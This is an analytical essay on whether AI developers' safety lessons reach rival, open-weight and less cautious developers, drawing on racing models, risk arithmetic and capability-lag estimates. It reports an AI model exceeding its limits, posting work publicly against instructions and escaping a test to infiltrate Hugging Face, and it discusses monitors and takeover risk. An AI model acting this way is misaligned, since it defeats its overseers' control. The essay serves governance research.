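# Whether AI safety lessons bind fast followers, open-weight releasers and less cautious developers

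## What a deployment lesson is, and why other developers matter

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in steps, so that a developer can correct the faults seen in use before the next step. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has adopted it as a principle, and some of its rivals describe their approach to risk in similar terms. Each step can yield a deployment lesson, which is knowledge of a fault or hazard, gained by testing or using a system, together with the fix for it.

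Many developers build AI systems, and a lesson protects the public only from systems whose developers act on it. If one company fixes a dangerous fault and another deploys an equally capable system a few months later without the fix, the danger may return almost unchanged. The harm could come from misuse, where a person uses a model to do something harmful, such as commit fraud or attack a computer network. It could also come from misalignment, where a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend.

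### The case for learning by release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, proposed deploying weaker versions of AGI first to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The developer would learn by releasing systems and quickly correcting problems. Legislators and the public would see the technology for themselves and could regulate it while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* also argues that society needs time to adjust.

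OpenAI set out the theory behind this in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once pictured AGI as a sudden jump, which meant the only useful practice was to treat weak systems with outsized caution. That is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses. It now expects a continuous series of systems, each similar enough to the last for experience to carry over, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in this account and of favouring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is more about the burden of proof than the value of experience. OpenAI concedes in the post that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for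 later ones.

Both statements also leave room to stop releasing, or to release only to trusted users. The word "deployment" has since come to cover much that happens before the public sees anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use by staff and external release. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. So a growing share of the lessons arises inside companies, and outsiders learn of them only if the company publishes.

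Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extended the idea from products to the rules that govern them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have specified protections in place if its models show a specified dangerous capability. Nobody can quantify the risks of AI systems that don't yet exist the way nuclear regulators quantify the risk of core damage, and Karnofsky thought that mature risk management might take decades. He therefore wanted companies to publish rough commitments early and revise them often, and he asked critics to watch the pace of revision rather than complain about missing rigour. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose commitments he discussed. He also admitted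 that many companies had published no such commitments, which leaves them with nothing to revise.

### What it answers: the single try

The case for releasing AI in steps is largely a response to the premise that humanity gets only one try at aligning powerful AI. The best-known version of that premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *AGI Ruin* states that alignment has to work on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure there kills everyone and leaves nobody to correct it. Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems yield plenty of information, but he doubts that it will hold for stronger ones.

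Yudkowsky (2026) returned to this in May with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where he recalled the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit, despite ground tests, experience with earlier probes and a sound knowledge of the physics. His comparison with money is more telling. Watching how somebody handles ten dollars won't show whether to trust them with a billion, since they can work out when theft would pay.

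Joe Carlsmith (2024) had already disputed the premise in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He pointed out that people can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, including from catching an AI in an attempt to take power, and that the moon landing succeeded on the first attempt after engineers had practised in safer settings. How much such practice helps depends on how closely the safe setting resembles the dangerous one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called this a quantitative disagreement about how much transfers, which seems right, though neither side can measure it yet.

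All of this concerns the transfer of lessons from weak systems to strong ones. Lessons also have to pass from the developer that learned them to other developers, and success with the first transfer does not ensure the second. Suppose OpenAI does learn from each model how to make the next one safe. A rival that skipped those steps still faces its own first try, with only the part of OpenAI's experience it has picked up and chosen to use. *AGI Ruin* also makes this point, claiming that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can. MIRI does not show how it derived those figures, and the claim is better read as an illustration of the problem than as a forecast.

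### The four parts of a lesson

A deployment lesson has four parts: knowledge of the fault, a technique that fixes it, the willingness to commit the resources the fix requires, and the ability to apply the fix to systems already in use. Some of these parts pass between developers more easily than others.

Suppose a carmaker learns from garages that one of its brake hoses rubs against the wheel on tight turns and splits after a few years. The knowledge is which hose fails, on which cars and under what conditions. The technique might be a bracket that holds the hose clear. Somebody must then be willing to pay for brackets on new and old cars while competitors spend nothing. Finally, the carmaker needs a way to reach the cars already on the road, which it has because a registry lists their owners.

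Suppose a second carmaker uses the same hose. It gets the knowledge for free from the recall notice, and it can copy the bracket, perhaps with some refitting if its wheel arch has a different shape. But it must find the will to act on its own, because it has to pay for its own recall. Its power to reach old cars depends on how it sold them. If it shipped kits for strangers to assemble, alter and resell, it has no list of owners to write to.

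A real lesson from the summer of 2026 divides in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first let a limited group of staff use. At obstacles where earlier models had given up, this one often tried to find a way around, sometimes outside the limits set for it. The knowledge was that the model behaved this way, which the existing tests had missed. The technique combined new tests built from the observed failures, training to keep instructions in view over long runs, and a monitor that reviews the model's full sequence of actions and can pause a session. The fix meant suspending access, and then accepting a deliberately conservative first version that interrupted legitimate work. OpenAI had the power to apply the fix because the model ran only on the company's own systems.

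When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI was reporting on its own fix and published no rates, but its account still shows the cycle that the advocates describe. The company added that the challenges "will not be unique to OpenAI".

The same episode gives a small example of how capabilities spread. In one incident, the model posted a better training method to a public contest, against its instructions. OpenAI withdrew the entry quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and a string of later records built on it, including one by a model from Anthropic. The method was useful to anyone who read it, whereas another developer who wants a monitor for long-running models has to build one, run it, and put up with the interruptions.

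### Open and closed models, and where safeguards sit

Who can apply a fix depends mostly on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that are needed to run it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. People often call such models "open source", but their developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves (Hall, 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*).

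Safeguards divide along a similar line. A model-level safeguard is trained into the model itself, such as a learned refusal of harmful requests. A system-level safeguard operates around the model, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, account bans, and limits on who gets access. Developers combine the two kinds because neither blocks all misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in its second update that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

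Publishing a model's weights removes many of the developer's safeguards. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to screen or monitor its use, and can retrain the model to drop its refusals. *Beyond the binary*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, states that such models cannot be contained once released. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the 2026 edition of the international report also describes misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace.

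Developers' control over their models can also hinder legitimate users. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted to examine the malicious code with commercial American models, but the models refused some of the work because of safeguards meant to stop attackers. According to Hall, the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. A follower that decides against copying a leader's safeguard may therefore sometimes have a better reason than carelessness.

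### Three kinds of developer

A fast follower roughly matches the leaders' capabilities some months later. An open-weight releaser publishes its models' weights. A less cautious closed developer keeps control of its models and could fix them, but spends less on fixes than the leaders do.

These categories overlap. A company that trails the leaders by half a year and publishes its weights is both a fast follower and an open-weight releaser, and several Chinese developers fit that description. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. But a follower can be careful and keep its weights closed, and a careless developer with closed weights can be among the leaders. Leaders can also publish weights, and in 2023 OpenAI listed open-sourcing among the ways it meant to spread the use of AI.

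These three groups deserve separate treatment because each tends to lack a different part of the lesson. A fast follower may want to do the right thing but not know about a fault that a leader found in private, or its model may be so different that the leader's technique doesn't fit. Publication by the leaders helps such a developer. A conscientious open-weight releaser can know everything the leaders know and train in every refusal they use, but it still cannot recall copies of its model if a new fault turns up a month later. A less cautious closed developer has the means and probably the knowledge, but it lacks the will, and another technical paper is unlikely to change that.

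### The objection in steps

Put as an argument, the worry about other developers runs as follows.

1. Other developers soon reach capabilities similar to those of the leaders.
2. Their systems lack the fixes that the leaders have learned.
3. Those systems can cause the harm by themselves, however safe the leaders' systems are.
4. Nobody compels these developers to adopt the fixes, and nobody contains what their systems do.

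If all four premises hold, the leaders' lessons delay that harm somewhat but leave its overall risk roughly unchanged. The third premise varies most from one harm to another. Where damage grows with the number of users, a leader that serves most of the market removes most of the damage when it fixes a fault. But a determined attacker can pick whichever model refuses least. In the case of misalignment, a badly built system could cause harm in ordinary use, without any attacker, if it were capable enough.

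Karnofsky gave an early version of this argument in 2022, focusing on misalignment. He divided developers of powerful AI into cautious and incautious actors and compared their situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine endangers all the racers. Cautious actors may cause the disaster themselves if they hurry, but if they hold back, someone less careful may deploy first. He hoped that at any given time the cautious actors would together have the power to "contain" the incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. He found the outlook nerve-wracking even on the generous assumption that safety takes only about 10 per cent more effort, because so many players might choose not to make that effort.

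Accepting the four premises doesn't settle what the leaders ought to do. Karnofsky did not conclude that careful developers should withdraw, since that would probably leave the incautious with the stronger systems. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a similar observation to argue against restrictions. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, limits on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

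Defenders of iterative deployment have three replies. The first is that norms spread as leaders publish what they learn and others adopt it. For example, OpenAI reports that 16 leading laboratories signed a set of safety commitments at a global summit. The second is that law can compel developers who aren't influenced by norms. The third is that lead time, the interval before others catch up, lets society prepare, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats. The 2026 international report recommends both measures, according to IISD's summary.

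## When one careless developer is enough, and why followers cut corners

Whether one developer can cause the harm alone depends on how developers' precautions combine. Economists described the main possibilities decades before today's AI companies existed.

### Weakest link, sum and best shot

Protection from a shared danger is a public good, since everyone benefits from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Economists traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, a community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, and smaller contributions add nothing.

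A takeover by a misaligned AI system is a weakest-link risk, meaning that its size depends mainly on the least careful actor. If one system is capable enough to seize power, people gain little from the good behaviour of all the others. Fraud risk is closer to additive, because each scam has its own victims and total losses grow with the use of poorly guarded models. Flaws in widely used software follow the best-shot rule, under which one success can be enough. One developer's model can find a flaw, and the patch protects everyone who installs it, even against attackers whose models have no safeguards. Misuse can fall into any of these categories. Help with a biological weapon, for example, is a weakest-link risk because one capable model that provides it is enough.

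Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short least under the weakest-link rule, more under the sum rule, and most under the best-shot rule. Anyone who shirks on a weakest-link task reduces what they themselves receive, so nobody can leave the work to others. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when one person's failure may doom the whole community.

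That is reassuring only if the contributors have similar reasons to try. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, written with computer security in mind, considers contributors whose reasons differ. The party with the least to gain from reliability, relative to what its effort costs, then sets the level for everybody, and the others have no reason to exceed it. Adding parties makes such a system less reliable, because a bigger group is more likely to include one for whom precautions are very expensive. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, adding parties makes the system more reliable. AI developers differ a good deal in what they spend on safety and in how dangerous they think their products are, so Varian's version seems the better guide.

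### Ten invented developers

Most of a weakest-link risk can come from one developer. In a made-up example, nine developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or about 5.9%. The table gives the same calculation after some of the developers become ten times safer.

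| Who becomes ten times safer | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.9% |
| The nine careful developers | 5.1% |
| The careless developer alone | 1.4% |
| All ten | 0.6% |

The nine developers might work for years to reduce the total risk by less than one percentage point. Even if they eliminated their own risk, 5% would remain. This is a softened form of Hirshleifer's rule, since every developer still adds to the total. If all ten were at 0.1%, the total would be about 1%, and no developer's improvement would matter more than another's.

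Multiplying the figures assumes that the developers fail independently. But developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so a hidden flaw in a common technique could make several fail together. This has little effect here, because the chance that at least one developer fails must still lie between 5%, the tenth developer's own risk, and 5.9%, the sum of all ten figures.

A more doubtful assumption is that each developer's risk stays the same when the others change theirs. The tenth developer might copy what the other nine learn, in which case the table understates the value of their work. The tenth might also respond to their caution by hurrying.

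The answer is different for fraud. Suppose people use AI models a billion times a year, with nine careful developers serving 95% of those uses and one careless developer serving 5%. If 10 uses per million of the careful developers' models end in a successful fraud, and 50 per million of the careless developer's, there are 9,500 frauds a year from the careful developers' models and 2,500 from the careless developer's. If the careful developers cut their fraud rate to a tenth, the total falls from 12,000 to 3,450, or by about 71%, even if the careless developer changes nothing.

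This depends on how careless the tenth developer is. At 500 frauds per million uses, it would account for 25,000 of 34,500 frauds, and the same effort by the nine would remove only a quarter of the total. Fraudsters can also switch models, and if half of those the nine turn away succeed with the tenth developer's model, half of the benefit is lost. A careless developer's small market share is therefore reassuring only if it also has a small share of the people with bad intentions.

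### Why teams that know the danger still race

Developers may skimp on precautions even when they understand the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which every team does so. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

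A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). The remaining variable, µ, measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot on its rivals by dropping precautions.

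The model's Nash equilibrium is the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds danger in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and five teams on 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still run a 60% risk.

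The version of the model in which every team knows every other's capability is more informative about fast followers. In this version, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its capability lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by dropping its own precautions and winning. A follower that never wins can therefore still determine how safe the winner is by being close behind.

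Reducing enmity always helps in this model. Bova and colleagues studied one way to do this, a pledge by all competitors to donate part of any enormous profits. If the firms valued the donated money as highly as their own, a pledge of half would halve the effective enmity, and the leader in the example could double its safety level to 0.8. The assumption is generous, and the pledge only takes effect once every competitor has signed.

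Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single race with a single winner, so their model leaves out iterative deployment. It is most useful for showing why good intentions may not be enough. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) makes a similar point about rivals who choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the contest but also more likely to cause a catastrophe. In every equilibrium where nobody randomises, all the rivals choose the same restrictions, even if some fear the catastrophe far more than others do. Careful developers therefore could not coexist for long with a careless one in such a contest.

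### Whether a shared fix makes the laggard safer

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors that casts some doubt on whether leaders can reduce the dangers of racing by giving away their safety research. It starts from a hypothetical breakthrough that lets developers align most systems with little loss of performance. In this scenario, every company learns the technique, but a few years later the systems on the market are as dangerous as before.

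The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Cyclists with helmets may ride faster, though usually not fast enough to cancel the helmet's benefit. A developer that can now build the same system more safely can also build a more powerful one at the old level of risk, and competition gives it more reason to do so. In the model, this can cancel the whole safety benefit.

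The effect of a safety improvement depends on how reckless the developer was beforehand. A developer that already pushes performance as far as it practically can has no room to push further, so every improvement in safety lowers the risk. A moderately careful developer has been holding some performance back, and a small improvement in safety may tempt it to push harder. Sharing safety research therefore does the most good, surprisingly, with the developers that care least, provided they use it. With the others, only a large improvement is sure to help.

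Modeling Cooperation adds that sharing a safety fix could raise total risk only under quite restrictive assumptions, and considers this highly unlikely in practice. The realistic danger is that the fix reduces risk by less than its inventors hoped. That is a weak reason to keep safety research secret, but a somewhat stronger reason to ask how followers will use the safety margin they gain.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states competing over a risky technology. If the rivalry is only moderate or the laggard's capability is low, the laggard waits until it catches up before using the technology. But if the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners in the hope of gaining an advantage, and closing the gap would reduce the shared risk. This complicates the lesson from Armstrong and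 colleagues' model, in which the leader is safest with a wide gap behind it. A wide gap is safe in both models, but in the later one a middling gap can be worse than none. Companies may not be as hostile to each other as rival states are, so it is unclear how often a lagging company would cut corners in this way.

### An experiment with a small race

All of this is deduced from assumptions about how competitors behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed people playing a simple version of the race, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants from 172 pairs, each playing a company developing a technology against one competitor.

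In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was in front at the end won a large prize. However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the task. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

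The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with one of 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from an analysis that the researchers devised later. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind went with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next. (Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it does not happen, so the rise in probability is smaller.)

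"Drives" is too strong a word for that result, which is barely statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048). When the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round, the effect shrinks and the p-value rises to 0.113. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients point slightly the other way, with those further ahead a little more likely to choose Unsafe again.

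Players' response to the opponent was a more robust finding. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had played Unsafe. Some companies have reserved the right to respond in much the same way, through competitor clauses in their safety policies that let them relax commitments if rivals do not keep comparable ones.

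Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer whose system causes a catastrophe harms everyone else too. This could make real companies more reckless than the players, because others bear much of the loss, or more careful, because the loss is so much greater than in the experiment.

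### Racing when everyone shares the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research into more capable models. The model covers a dangerous period that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three stood to gain.

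In Gan's main scenario, racing developers cross this stretch in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on each developer's spending on capability research would lengthen it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. The gap arises because each developer counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds, and because arriving early improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to the prize in this scenario, and 44% in one that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

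The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted how strongly the prize attracts developers until the racing ones put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore estimates how large the consequences of racing would be under one set of assumptions, but it cannot show that developers race. For much shorter dangerous periods, it cannot reproduce the assumed behaviour.

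According to its results, if one careful developer adopts the slower pace alone, rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Each developer also races harder when there are more of them. Requiring all developers to put a quarter of their computing power into safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, because they keep racing.

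Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear all of the danger its research added. This runs against the usual worry about openness, but Gan acknowledges that actual releases fall far short of this ideal, since they come late and leave much out. Gan's model also concerns loss of control, whereas much of the case against publishing weights concerns misuse.

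Economists disagree about whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found the danger lowest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability. Gan describes another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. The findings probably differ because the firms have different aims. In a single race to finish first, a firm gambles when it knows a rival is close, but firms that have agreed to go slowly need a way to check that the other is doing so.

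### What might blunt the danger

A careless developer may lack the capability to do the worst harm. If catastrophe requires a system as strong as the leaders', a developer that trails them poses no such risk until it catches up. In the invented example, if a tenth developer reached the dangerous level only halfway through the year, that year's total risk would be about 3.4% instead of 5.9%. The total would return to 5.9% the next year unless someone had used the delay to reduce the risk.

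Careful developers might also use their own AIs for defence. Karnofsky, who was already at Anthropic when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025, thinks that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins, and that several responsible companies could have their AIs detect and counter a rogue one. If so, even a takeover attempt is not purely a weakest-link risk, because the strength of the careful developers also matters. The argument is stronger for an AI that needs months to gather power than for a pathogen that somebody has already released.

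Developers also have a reason for restraint because they bear some of the harm from their own carelessness, and nobody profits from a catastrophe that kills them and their customers. This reason is not always enough. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner also loses everything in a disaster and still cuts corners. When Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies for their game, starting Safe and then copying the opponent became the only equilibrium at a maximum private risk of 90%. At lower levels, always playing Unsafe could still be an equilibrium. Self-interest seems to restrain developers when they expect to bear most of the loss themselves, but they bear little of the loss from fraud. Varian concluded that in weakest-link cases the law should make a party pay for a failure only if its care fell below a set standard, because charging it for every failure would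 not generally produce the right amount of effort.

Karnofsky mainly objects to the idea that everyone in the AI race would like to leave it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which many companies would prefer to take less risk and trust between developers would make cooperation easier. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this explains almost nothing about the problem, because too many players do not want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept them for a chance at an enormous business. If everyone who shared his concerns left the industry, he expects that progress would slow only slightly and that the remaining companies would welcome the news.

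The claim suits Karnofsky's employer, since it makes staying in the race look responsible, and his marriage gives him a large financial interest in the company. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether rivals would relax at least a little if a leading company withdrew. Karnofsky replied that most of the slowdown would come from losing the people who had left, but neither offered a measurement.

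The two accounts can both be partly right. A few developers who see no danger may set the pace, and others who would rather go slowly may follow for fear of falling behind. Agreements could then restrain the reluctant racers but not the willing ones, who matter most for a weakest-link risk. Karnofsky puts some hope in safety measures cheap enough for the willing companies to adopt even if they don't share his fears. He thinks that getting the risk really low would require everyone to follow the same rules, which would take government policy.

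## How soon others catch up, and what the lead time is good for

How soon a trailing developer becomes as dangerous as the leaders depends on its capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and the developer's release of a model that performs as well on the same tests. This lag is the lead time defenders have. Nearly all published estimates of it compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they leave out careless developers with closed weights, who may already be level with the leaders.

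### Two ways to measure a lag

The simpler way to measure the lag is to look back from each new model. For a series of major open-weight releases since 2024, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a general index of capability to when the open weights became public. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because a lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better. Earlier models had lags at release of 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 95 days (Kimi K3) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1). Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days.

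Raschka notes that release dates can mislead because a developer may have had a better model in private for some time. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese developer Z.ai probably holds its models for only days before release, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tend to hold theirs for months. If so, the leaders' technical advantage is larger than the dates suggest. Defenders gain from those extra months only if the leaders warn them before release.

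The other way is statistical and comes from school examinations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. CAISI (2026) gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = 1/2, so a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares when leading American and Chinese models reached the same capability.

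In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, the DeepSeek model should solve it about 7% of the time. The DeepSeek model scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

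### Estimates from two months to ten

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the main long attack than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders, so the upper end of AISI's range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag.

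GLM-5.2 also lags by different amounts on different capabilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likens its overall capabilities to those of a model from six months earlier, December 2025, but its cyber capabilities to those of a model from February. CAISI estimated a cyber lag of about four months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a longer lag for the same model.

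For capabilities in general, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three. The browser maker Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in a September report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time.

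| Source | Date of estimate | Follower | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025, internal | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
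| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, in Kumari | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

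The choice of tasks explains much of the spread in estimates of the lag. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models two months old. The lag was eight months on CAISI's tests, which were fixed in advance and included some that nobody outside had seen. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% against 60%. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faults can lower the scores.

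Testers also differ in how much work they allow. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and AISI set a limit of 2.5 million for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each long attack. CAISI's limits for its agent tests were 500,000 or 1 million tokens, weighted by its own formula. A tight limit lowers the score of a model that needs many tokens to finish a task. The limit seems to have mattered little for AISI's short tasks, because GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI raised it to 50 million tokens.

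Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, and thinks this led it to underestimate them slightly. Attackers with a particular goal may put more effort into elicitation than AISI did.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that the gap between the US and China has widened by CAISI's measure, while it has stayed roughly constant on an independent index. But CAISI's later estimates of China's lag in cyber capabilities are shorter, and its four-month estimate for GLM-5.3 is below Epoch's figure. This is hard to reconcile with a wish to belittle Chinese models.

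The evidence that the lag is shrinking is weaker than AISI's two ranges suggest. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, the 4.4-month lag would disappear in about 11 months. The bigger problem with this projection is that it extends two short trends so far, but Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. Epoch's general estimates of the lag rose from three months to four. AISI also warned that its July result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber capability it had seen in two closed models in April.

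### The joint test of Kimi K3

British and American government testers jointly examined the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, one of the followers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings between those dates.

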